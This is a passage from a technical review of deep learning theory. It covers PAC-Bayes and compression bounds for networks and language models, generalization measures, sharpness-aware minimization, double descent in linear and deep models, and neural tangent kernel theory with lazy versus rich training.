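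Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary training finds such regions. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 MNIST images, simplifying the task to telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then ran a second optimization that adjusted the mean and variance of every weight to minimize the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights because the trained weights are closer to those than to zero.

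For a network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons, the penalty was 5,144, or about 0.01 per parameter. The formula above turns this into a bound of about 24%, and a sharper version of the theorem gives 16.1%. The bound applies to a network that draws fresh random weights for every prediction, which had a test error of 3.4%. The original trained network had a test error of 1.8% but no guarantee. Its weights were near the centre of the final distribution, however, so the tolerance to noise seems to come from the solution that gradient descent found. With random labels, the penalty rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

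Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with many more parameters than examples. The bounds were still retrodictions, because the pair set out to explain what Zhang and colleagues had already observed.

### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no maximum, but the bounds above require one. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small uniform probability for every token. They also treated each whole document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on one another.

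"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" bounded the loss of a compressed 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at 12.12 bits per token. The compressed model's measured loss was 10.53, and guessing at random gives 15.62. The same model trained normally reached a loss of 4.35, but its bound was 70.76. The bound was therefore informative only for the compressed model, which often wrote ungrammatical text, and not for the model people would want to use.

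In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated each token as an example, because there are far more tokens than documents. Tokens depend on the ones before them, so they used Azuma's inequality, which allows for this dependence. Having 1.2 trillion tokens allowed much larger model files, and they used publicly released models that others had rounded to two bits per parameter. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2, the bound was 4.28 bits, compared with 14.97 for guessing.

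This bound limits the average loss when each next token is redrawn and the text before it stays the same, so it doesn't cover new contexts. A held-out test set can't measure that average directly, because a long passage normally occurs with only one continuation. The bound was also worse for the 70-billion-parameter model, at 6.39 bits, although larger models had lower training losses. A file ten times as long makes the penalty about three times as large.

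Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, whatever their size. They proved a sharper inequality, in which the largest penalty is proportional to the file size per token rather than to its square root. In their example, with three bits per parameter, the training loss is about 2 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) and the bound is about 1.8 nats higher, compared with a loss of about 11 for random guessing. The actual gap between training and test loss is extremely small for models that see their data only once. The bound applies to a version of the model with rounded parameters and smoothed predictions.

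| Source | Network covered | Bound | Measured loss or error | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Randomized MNIST network | 16.1% | 3.4% | 50% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 trained in compressed form | 12.12 bits | 10.53 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-7B rounded to 2 bits | 4.28 bits | No direct measurement | 14.97 bits |
| Finzi and colleagues, worked example | Rounded and smoothed model | About 3.8 nats | About 2 nats (training) | About 11 nats |

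Finzi and colleagues evaluated their bound on the Pythia family of open models and found that it improved with model size. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, though, the largest penalty in the bound stayed constant. To argue that it should shrink, they used the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss to estimate how much information the model absorbs. That amount grew more slowly than the dataset, so the information per token fell. But the calculation takes the shape of the loss curve as given, and they acknowledge that it does not explain why the models are so simple.

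### Which measures track generalization

A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. Sharpness measures, including PAC-Bayes ones, did best on average in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, but Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked at the worst cases in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They made 1.6 million ranking evaluations of 24 measures across different environments, meaning particular changes to the experimental settings. For every measure, there was at least one environment in which it always mispredicted whether generalization would improve or worsen. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of environments, but only on a single dataset of house numbers.

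*Position*, a 2025 paper by Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis, shows that small changes in training can greatly alter such measures. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on small pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which adds up the products of weights along every route from input to output. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and no longer changed in a consistent direction, although test error barely differed between the two.

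A PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimizer, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Defenders of these measures can reply that optimizers do affect generalization, so a measure should respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree, and object only to large changes in a measure when the test error stays the same.

Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of 2022. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the penalty for its description hardly changed. The bound was tight mainly because the compressed network already made many errors on its training data. They conclude that such a bound arguably measures the quality of the compression rather than explaining why the original network generalizes.

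The measure that did best in the tests uses the probability that randomly chosen weights would fit the training set. It ranked the datasets correctly and tracked the fall in error as the amount of data grew. But the approximation used to compute it ignores the optimizer and feature learning, so the measure can't help anyone choose between two ways of training the same network.

### Was generalization ever mysterious?

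Wilson argues that the success of overparameterized networks needed no new theory of generalization. His explanation is a soft inductive bias: the model can represent almost anything, but among the functions that fit the data it prefers simple ones. His main example is a polynomial with terms up to *x*¹⁵⁰ and the loss

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^{\,j} w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The penalty on each coefficient *w*ⱼ increases with the power of *x*, so the model fits a line when the data lie on one but uses the higher powers to fit pure noise exactly. It can therefore memorize random data and still generalize from structured data, like the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. They had concluded that nobody had a precise measure by which such large models are simple, and Wilson answers that compressed file size is one.

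The historical part of his case is strong. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds existed before 2000, and in 1995 the physicist David MacKay wrote that Bayesians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. Not everyone believed that large models must overfit. But the general theorems did not imply that a particular neural network would be compressible. Researchers learned that by training networks and compressing them.

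The argument also doesn't explain how training produces a simple solution, since a bound based on file size shows only that such a solution will generalize. The polynomial is biased toward low powers because Wilson added a penalty to its loss, but a network trained without regularization has no such penalty.

Wilson's partial answer is that simple solutions may fill most of the space of parameter settings that fit the data. He cites experiments in which researchers drew random parameters until they found some with a low loss, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. If this holds for large networks, gradient descent doesn't need its own bias toward simple solutions. But this would not explain why the architecture makes simple functions take up so much of that space, and Wilson calls the stronger simplicity bias of larger models an open question.

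### What practitioners gained

Held-out data still give engineers a much tighter guarantee than PAC-Bayes does. For the MNIST networks, Dziugaite and Roy report an error of at most around 3% using held-out data, compared with 16% to 22% from PAC-Bayes. Theorists mostly borrowed methods from engineers, rather than the reverse. The language-model bounds, for example, rely on rounding and compression techniques that engineers had developed to make models cheaper to run. Simon and colleagues' list of ways theory has begun to help practitioners includes no generalization bounds.

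Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is the best candidate for an exception. Pierre Foret and three co-authors introduced it in 2020 and motivated it with a PAC-Bayes bound. Two of them, Hossein Mobahi and Behnam Neyshabur, had worked on the comparison in which sharpness measures did best. Ordinary training minimizes the loss at the current weights, whereas SAM minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

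$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \varepsilon)$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that most increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This requires two gradient calculations instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation per step. Zhang and Louis report that SAM typically improves accuracy.

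SAM does fairly well on the four tests. Its inventors had a theoretical reason for the method before they tried it, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed in 1997 that flat solutions generalize. SAM works in realistic networks and changed how some people train them. But users have to tune ρ, and the theory does not predict how much accuracy will improve.

It is also doubtful that the bound explains the improvement. Sharpness depends partly on how the weights are scaled. In the single temperature neuron, changing *w* from 1 to 10 and *a* from 0.5 to 0.05 leaves every prediction the same, but a small nudge to *a* now alters the output ten times as much. The PAC-Bayes theorem concerns the average loss under random noise. Foret and his co-authors replaced that average with the worst case, which makes the guarantee looser, yet Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion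 found in 2022 that worst-case nudges improve accuracy much more than random ones. They also found that the benefit depends on computing the nudge separately for small batches of examples, which has no counterpart in the bound.

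## Double descent

Generalization bounds put an upper limit on a model's error on new data. Other research examines how that error changes as the model grows. In the textbook account, it follows a U-shaped curve and is lowest at an intermediate size. A model with too few parameters underfits because it misses real patterns in the data, and one with too many overfits because it also fits accidents of the particular examples. A model large enough to fit its training data exactly should be well past the best size.

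In many experiments, as a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*.

Polynomial fitting is enough to produce double descent. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 to 51 evenly spaced values of a function that rises steeply in the middle. At first, the fit improves as the degree increases. Then the polynomials start to swing wildly between the points near both ends, a problem known since 1901. Beyond degree 50, there are more coefficients than points, and the error falls again.

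### Why the error peaks

Linear regression has the same peak, and its mathematics is short enough to follow. Suppose each example *x* has *p* features, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Such features are isotropic, meaning that their distribution is the same in every direction. The label is *y* = β · *x* plus random noise of variance σ², and the learner estimates the coefficients β from *n* examples.

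Ordinary least squares has a single solution when there are fewer features than examples, but when there are more, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Minimum-norm regression chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is also the set gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero. We calculate the excess error, which is the average squared error on new examples minus the unavoidable error σ².

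Noise in the labels causes part of it. Let *X* be the *n* × *p* table of features. Below the threshold, the noise shifts the estimated coefficients by an expected squared distance of σ² times the average trace of (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Entry *j* is 1 divided by the squared length of whatever remains of feature *j*'s column after the other columns have reproduced as much of it as they can. That remainder has *n* − *p* + 1 random dimensions, and the average of 1 over its squared length is 1/(*n* − *p* − 1). There are *p* such entries. Above the threshold, the argument is the same with examples and features exchanged, so

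$$\text{noise term} = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & p \le n-2 \\[2ex] \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & p \ge n+2 \end{cases}$$

For the three values of *p* in between, the expected error is infinite, as Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. Near the threshold, each feature or example adds very little information that the others don't already contain. The regression needs huge coefficients to use that information, which magnify the noise.

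The other part of the excess error is bias, which appears only above the threshold. The *n* examples reveal β only along *n* of the *p* dimensions, and minimum-norm regression sets the rest to zero. A random choice of *n* dimensions captures on average a fraction *n*/*p* of the squared length of β, so the bias term is

$$\|\beta\|^2 \left(1 - \frac{n}{p}\right)$$

The table gives both terms for 100 examples, with ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04.

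| Features *p* | Noise term, as a multiple of σ² | Noise term | Bias term | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

From 110 features to 1,000, the noise term falls by a factor of 100 because the model can fit the labels with many small coefficients, but the bias grows by more than the noise term shrinks. The lowest error above the threshold is about 0.37, at 126 features, which is nine times the error at 50 features. Always predicting zero gives an excess error of 1, and the errors of the largest models approach that. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2022) shows that for isotropic features, the lowest error always occurs below the threshold if the model includes every feature that matters.

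### When the larger model wins

That condition is unusual, since a small model normally leaves out something relevant. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider 100 relevant features and 40 examples, with the same signal and noise as in the table, and give the model a random selection of the features. Each added feature now also supplies some of the signal that the model was missing. According to their formula, the excess error is 1 with no features, rises as features are added up to the threshold, and then falls to about 0.63 with all 100, well below its lowest value before the threshold.

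The very large model again has a higher error than a smaller one if somebody knows which features to pick. When the squared coefficients shrink as 1/*j*² and the model takes the largest first, the same formula gives an error of about 0.08 with 14 features. So in this example the very large model is a good choice only for people who can't tell in advance which features are useful. Belkin, Hsu and Xu think this uncertainty is common in machine learning and less so in the sciences, where researchers often design their features carefully.

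Hastie and colleagues also found a case in which the error can keep falling beyond the threshold, however many features the model has. This can happen when all the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, like readings from a hundred inaccurate thermometers in one room, because each new feature adds information about those variables. Of their linear models, this one is the closest to what people see in neural networks.

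### Thirty years of earlier sightings

The 2019 papers made double descent famous, but Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) trace it to work three decades earlier in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. In 1989 F. Vallet and two co-authors trained minimum-norm classifiers on artificial data and saw the peak. They varied the number of examples rather than the number of features, which moves a model across the threshold in the opposite direction. In a companion paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989) linked the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix and proposed two remedies.

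Theoretical results followed almost at once. In 1990, Manfred Opper and three other physicists used statistical mechanics to prove that, for very large problems of certain kinds, the minimum-norm solution improves in both directions away from the point where the number of examples equals the number of parameters. At about the same time, Krogh and Hertz solved the training of a linear network exactly in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* and found an abrupt transition at that point. By 2000, Robert Duin had plotted curves for real data against the number of features, and they look much like the ones from 2019.

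In a paper whose first version dates from December 2018, Belkin and colleagues showed that the pattern was far more general. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits using random features, a method equivalent to a network with one hidden layer and fixed first-layer weights. At 10,000 features the classifier was useless. With many more features it beat the best small model, and the limit of infinitely many features, a form of kernel regression, did better still. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave a similar curve. Belkin and colleagues proposed that a larger class of functions contains smoother ones that also fit the data, and that training tends to produce them.

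They also suggested why so few people had noticed double descent. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or regularized their models, and engineers stopped training when test error stopped improving. The peak is also narrow, so an experimenter who tries only a few model sizes can easily miss it.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu released their exact linear calculations in March 2019, the same month that Hastie and colleagues released the first version of their paper. The calculations contain no fitted constants, but they were retrodictions of the experiments and, in part, of the physicists' results. Theorists are still adding cases. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) derives a double-descent curve for a solvable generative model, which learns to produce data instead of labelling it.

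### The peak in deep networks

A linear model reaches its interpolation threshold when it has as many parameters as training examples. For a network that sorts images into *K* classes, Belkin and colleagues expected the threshold to take *K* times as many parameters. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits in ten classes, and its test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons, as expected. But parameter counts are not a reliable guide for deeper networks. By the same reasoning, fitting ImageNet might take a billion parameters, yet in 2016 an Inception network with far fewer nearly memorized random ImageNet labels.

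In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) replaced the parameter count with a measure called effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches roughly zero training error. It depends on the labels and the length of training as well as on the network. They hypothesized that any change that increases effective model complexity will lower test error, except when this complexity is close to the actual number of training examples, where the change may lower or raise it.

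Most of the experiments in "Deep Double Descent" used image classifiers. In one experiment, ResNet-18 networks of many widths were trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), with wrong labels on 15% of the images. Test error fell, rose and fell again as width increased. The peak in test error moved towards larger networks when the training set was made harder to fit, whether by adding more wrong labels, using more examples, or randomly cropping and flipping the images.

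The peak also appeared as training time increased. A large network can fit more examples the longer it trains, so it crosses the threshold during a single run, and its test error fell, rose and fell again. With 10% of the labels wrong, the final error was sometimes lower than the first minimum. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data by the end of training had the old U-shaped curve, so stopping early was the right choice there.

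More training data could also make a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English. At some model sizes, a transformer trained on 18,000 samples had a higher test loss than one trained on 4,000, because the larger dataset had moved the peak to that size. The same effect follows from the linear formulas. With 100 features and the signal and noise from the table, the excess error rises from 0.54 at 50 examples to 1.00 at 95, then falls to 0.04 at 200. Vallet's 1989 curves, plotted against the number of examples, already showed this effect for linear classifiers.

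Experimenters therefore found double descent in deep networks without theorists having predicted it, although a theorist who knew the 1990 work had good reason to look for it. Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe came closest to a prediction in October 2017, when they analysed linear models mathematically and also reported the transition in neural networks. Few people knew this history. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, for example, a post written for alignment researchers on the day the Nakkiran paper appeared, credited the discovery to Belkin and his co-authors.

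The hypothesis about effective complexity is better described as a loose empirical law. Nakkiran and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose the cutoff for "roughly zero" training error, and no formal definition of how far from the threshold is far enough. Finding the threshold also requires training the networks, so the hypothesis does little to help an engineer predict where the peak will be. It did correctly connect model size, training time and amount of data, which nobody had done before for modern networks.

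### Does anyone training a model meet it?

The simplest remedy for the peak is regularization. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ‖β‖² to the squared error, much as weight decay does for a network. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2021) prove that for isotropic Gaussian features the best λ is *p*σ²/‖β‖², and that with this value adding examples never raises the expected error. They prove a similar result for increasing the model's size. With 100 features and 100 examples, where minimum-norm regression has an infinite expected error, the best λ is 4 and the excess error is about 0.18.

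Nobody knows σ² and β in practice, but Hastie and colleagues show that choosing λ by cross-validation, testing each value on examples held out from the fit, works equally well for very large problems. Tuning does not always remove the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem with two features in which optimally tuned ridge regression does slightly worse with two examples than with one. In their experiments with convolutional networks, though, tuned regularization also made test error fall steadily.

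Engineers routinely regularize and stop training early, so they have mostly avoided the peak without trying to. *Deep double descent*, OpenAI's summary of its 2019 experiments, says the effect appears without these precautions. Even then, a peak does not always appear. It was strongest when the training data had wrong labels. With the original labels, CIFAR-10 produced only a plateau, although networks trained on the harder CIFAR-100 had a true peak. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* reports that the peak can be faint or missing even without explicit regularization, and attributes this to how well the optimizer works.

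Jeffares and van der Schaar cite the results on regularization to argue that double descent is of little concern in practice. They also cite large studies of how loss changes with size in language models and vision transformers, which generally found no second descent because the loss never went back up. They suggest that regularization may be the reason. Another likely reason is that many language models are trained on most of their text only once and never come close to fitting it exactly, so they stay below the threshold.

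Repeated text is the main exception to the argument that double descent has little practical relevance. In 2022 Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on data with a small part repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of the training text, made an 800-million-parameter model perform like one half its size. In some runs test loss rose midway through training before falling again. They suspected that the damage is worst when a model can only just memorize the repeated data and uses much of its capacity to do so. The result gives practitioners a reason to remove duplicates from training data, but it came from an experiment on language models, not from the linear theory.

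Jeffares and van der Schaar object to explanations that fit one curiosity and nothing else, and they parody them by showing that the number of primes among a network's rounded parameters tracks test error through both double descent and grokking. They think a useful explanation has to revise some broader theory and predict something outside the setting in which it arose. Double descent is suitable for this because the experiments need few resources and simple models of it are solvable. They credit it with prompting new measures of model complexity, a method for setting learning rates layer by layer, and renewed study of memorization. They answer the objection that nobody can know in advance which research will be useful by arguing that a noisy guess is still better than a random one.

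The U-shaped curve is their best example of a broader theory that needed revising. Anyone who trusted it would stop enlarging a model once test error began to rise, and double descent shows that this can be a mistake. But many engineers had already stopped following that advice. Belkin and colleagues cite a 2017 tutorial by Ruslan Salakhutdinov to show that choosing a network large enough to fit its training data easily was by then considered good practice.

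## The neural tangent kernel

In 2018 theorists found that an infinitely wide network, under the usual scaling, behaves like a linear model even when training adjusts all its layers. The best digit classifier in Belkin and colleagues' work on double descent had infinitely many random features, but training adjusted only its output weights. The 2018 theory rests on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes NTK theory as one of the most successful tools for analysing how networks train and generalize. The theory is accurate for very wide networks trained in small steps, but it doesn't describe how most networks in use learn.

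### A network as a linear model

A smooth curve looks straight when magnified enough. In the same way, a network's output is nearly linear in its parameters θ as long as they stay close to their initial values θ₀:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, in which ∇*f* is the gradient of the output rather than of the loss. The approximation is linear in θ, but it can still be a complicated function of *x*.

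With *n* training examples and the average squared error as the loss, one gradient step changes θ by −(2η/*n*) times the sum of (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)∇*f*(*x*ᵢ). Substituting this into the expansion gives the change in the output at any input *x*:

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

The function *K* is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same parameters affect the outputs for both inputs in the same direction.

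For the single temperature neuron from the start, the output at 2 hours after dawn has slopes of 2, 1, 0.5 and 1 with respect to *a*, *w*, *b* and *c*, so *K*(2, 2) = 4 + 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 6.25. The output was 2 degrees too low. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts a rise of 2 × 0.01 × 6.25 × 2 = 0.25, to 1.25, and the true result was about 1.26. The same step raises the output at 4 hours, where *K*(4, 2) = 11.25, by about 0.45. An hour before dawn, the neuron is off and only *c* affects the output, which rises by 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.2, the formula predicts an output of 6, but the true output was 9.2 because the parameters moved too far for the linear approximation to hold.

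If the gradients hardly change during training, *K* stays fixed and the whole of training has an exact solution. Let **K** be the *n* × *n* table of kernel values between training inputs, and **k**(*x*) the list of values between *x* and each of them. Each step multiplies the list of training errors by (*I* − 2η**K**/*n*). With small steps and an invertible **K**, the errors shrink to zero, and the network ends at

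$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{f}_0)$$

where *f*₀ is the initial network and **f**₀ lists its outputs on the training inputs. This is kernel regression, which predicts by adding up similarities to the training examples with suitable weights. It is also the minimum-norm regression of the previous section, with the network's gradients as the features, since gradient descent finds the smallest change in θ that fits the data.

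### Why the weights of a wide network barely move

Consider a network with one hidden layer of *m* neurons and a factor of 1/√*m* in front:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \max(0,\,w_i x)$$

All the weights start as random Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The only training example has input 1 and a label 1 above the initial output. About half the neurons have a positive *w*ᵢ and are active. For these, the output's slope is *w*ᵢ/√*m* with respect to *a*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ/√*m* with respect to *w*ᵢ, so a typical slope is 1/√*m*. The active neurons have about *m* weights in total, so the squares of their slopes add up to *K*(1, 1) ≈ 1 at any width. The smallest change that raises the output by 1 moves each weight by its slope divided by *K*, which is also about 1/√*m*.

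| | Width 100 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in active neurons | 100 | 10,000 |
| Typical slope of the output | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Typical movement of a weight | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Typical contribution of one weight | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total change in the output | 1 | 1 |

A typical weight starts with a size of about 1, so it moves by about 10% in the network of width 100 and 1% in the network of width 10,000. The slopes depend on the weights, so they also change less in the wider network. The initial kernel also varies less across random initializations. The standard deviation of *K*(1, 1) is about 0.17 at width 100 and 0.017 at width 10,000.

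In this example, the two layers contribute equally to the kernel, and so to the change in the output. In deeper networks, too, the lower layers learn through the combined effect of many tiny weight changes. This differs from the account in the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, in which only the last layer's weights change noticeably in this limit.

The result depends on the factor of 1/√*m*. With 1/*m* instead, each slope is about 1/*m* and *K* is also about 1/*m*, so a typical weight has to move by about 1 at any width, and the hidden neurons change substantially. This is the mean-field limit, which leads to the learning-rate rules in the next section.

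### From random networks to trained ones

Neal (1994) began this line of work by asking what function a network computes before training. The output of a wide random network is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width, a random network with one hidden layer is a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Neal concluded that Bayesian learning with such priors does not require limiting the network's size to avoid overfitting. His conclusion came 22 years before Zhang and colleagues surprised theorists with large networks that generalize, but it applied to Bayesian inference, not gradient descent.

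Neal's argument did not supply the covariance function needed to make predictions. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, calculated it for certain networks with one hidden layer. Two decades later, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to deep networks by taking the layers to infinite width one after another. Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, let all the widths grow together, which is harder to analyse. Lee's group also tested the Gaussian process on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It often beat fully connected networks that the group had trained by gradient descent, and as those networks became wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process.

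In June 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, a network's kernel at initialization does not depend on the random draw of its parameters and stays constant throughout training. This limiting kernel depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the scale of its initial parameters. In their experiments, the kernel of a network 500 neurons wide grew visibly over 200 training steps, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed.

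Eight months later, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved that, with a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network's output and that of its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. In networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 MNIST images, the measured relative change in the weights fell as 1/√width in the first and last layers and as 1/width in the middle layers. A wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10, also stayed close to its linear approximation.

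These experiments confirmed an advance prediction, since the June 2018 theorem came first and has no fitted constants. But the experimenters chose widths and learning rates that suit the theory. They also found that the linear approximation gets worse as the dataset grows, unless the network also gets wider.

### Convergence, order of learning and test error

A network's loss has many valleys and saddle points, so it is not obvious that gradient descent should reach zero training error. If the kernel is fixed, there is a short proof that it does. The table **K** has *n* principal components, which are patterns of error across the training examples that each step only rescales. A step multiplies the error along component *i* by 1 − 2ηλᵢ/*n*, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the component's eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue is positive and η is below *n* divided by the largest eigenvalue,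 all the errors decay exponentially. For the single temperature neuron the limit is 1/6.25 = 0.16, which is why a learning rate of 0.2 made the loss rise. Several groups published convergence proofs for very wide networks in 2018 and 2019. These proofs were retrodictions, because experiments such as the one with random labels had already shown that large networks reach zero training error.

The same formula gives the order in which a network learns. On a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues, already divided by *n*, were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. Errors along the first component, which is nearly the same for every image, should therefore decay about 42 times as fast as errors along the second. They then gave networks a target that differed from the initial output only along the second component. A linear model would approach this target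 in a straight line, and wider networks strayed less from that line.

Components with small eigenvalues tend to be rapidly varying, noisy patterns, so a network that stops training early fits the broad pattern and leaves out much of the noise. This gave a reason for early stopping, which engineers were already using.

Theorists can also calculate how well kernel regression will do on new data. Simon and colleagues report accurate predictions of its average test error for arbitrary target functions, provided that the calculation takes account of the structure of the inputs. Without regularization, the standard approximation assigns each component a learnability between 0 and 1,

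$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \text{with } \kappa \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i = n$$

where the λᵢ are now eigenvalues for the whole distribution of inputs. The *n* examples are like a budget, and components with larger eigenvalues get more of it. If the target has a coefficient *v*ᵢ along component *i* and the labels contain noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on new examples is

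$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^2}\left(\sum_i (1-\mathcal{L}_i)^2 v_i^2 + \sigma^2\right)$$

With *p* equal components, each has learnability *n*/*p*, and the formula reproduces the error of minimum-norm regression beyond the double-descent peak. Users have to estimate the eigenvalues and coefficients from data, but they don't fit anything to the test errors. The formula is probably the most successful quantitative prediction in this part of the theory, but it predicts the error of a kernel model, so it is useful for an ordinary network only if that network behaves like a kernel model.

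### Lazy and rich training

In December 2018 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach published a note questioning whether ordinary networks behave like kernels. They later expanded it into *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018). They called training "lazy" when a model stays close to its linear approximation throughout. Researchers now call training "rich" when the hidden features change.

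Chizat and his co-authors showed that whether a model is lazy depends more on the scale of its output than on its number of parameters. Suppose a model's initial output is zero and we multiply its output by a large number α. To fit the same labels, the parameters need to move only about 1/α as far, so almost any smooth model becomes lazy. A wide network with the 1/√*m* factor is lazy for a similar reason.

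To test whether lazy training helps, they trained networks to imitate a small network with three hidden neurons. Test error was high at large widths with the 1/√*m* factor, but stayed near zero with 1/*m* because the neurons could turn towards the directions of the small network's three neurons.

They also multiplied the output of widened image classifiers by ten million to make them lazy. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

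| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4 | 91.0 |

Two older methods that learn no features scored 82.3% and 84.2%, so the lazy networks were weak even for linear models. The lazy networks' low training accuracy suggests that slow optimization was part of the problem. Their kernels have some eigenvalues so small that gradient descent would take extremely long to fit the corresponding components. Solving the kernel regression exactly avoids this problem and makes the comparison fairer.

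### Kernels against ordinary networks

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, made that comparison on CIFAR-10 and found that the result depends on the architecture. Infinite-width kernels beat finite fully connected networks, even those tuned with larger learning rates and weight decay. Averages of several finite networks matched the kernels, so the kernels' advantage seems to have come from removing the randomness of initialization. Convolutional networks that average their features over the whole image did better than the corresponding kernels, and averages of several such networks clearly beat the best kernel results. With data augmentation and careful preprocessing, the NTK for that architecture reached 83.7% accuracy.

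The Gaussian-process kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually did slightly better than the NTK and reached 84.8% accuracy. This fits poorly with the view that the NTK captures what the other layers learn. Ordinary training practices also weakened the match between networks and kernels. In convolutional networks without averaging, weight decay with early stopping added 10 to 15 percentage points, enough to overtake the kernels. The kernels also required a lot of computation, with one kernel for all of CIFAR-10 taking about 1,200 GPU hours for the averaging architecture.

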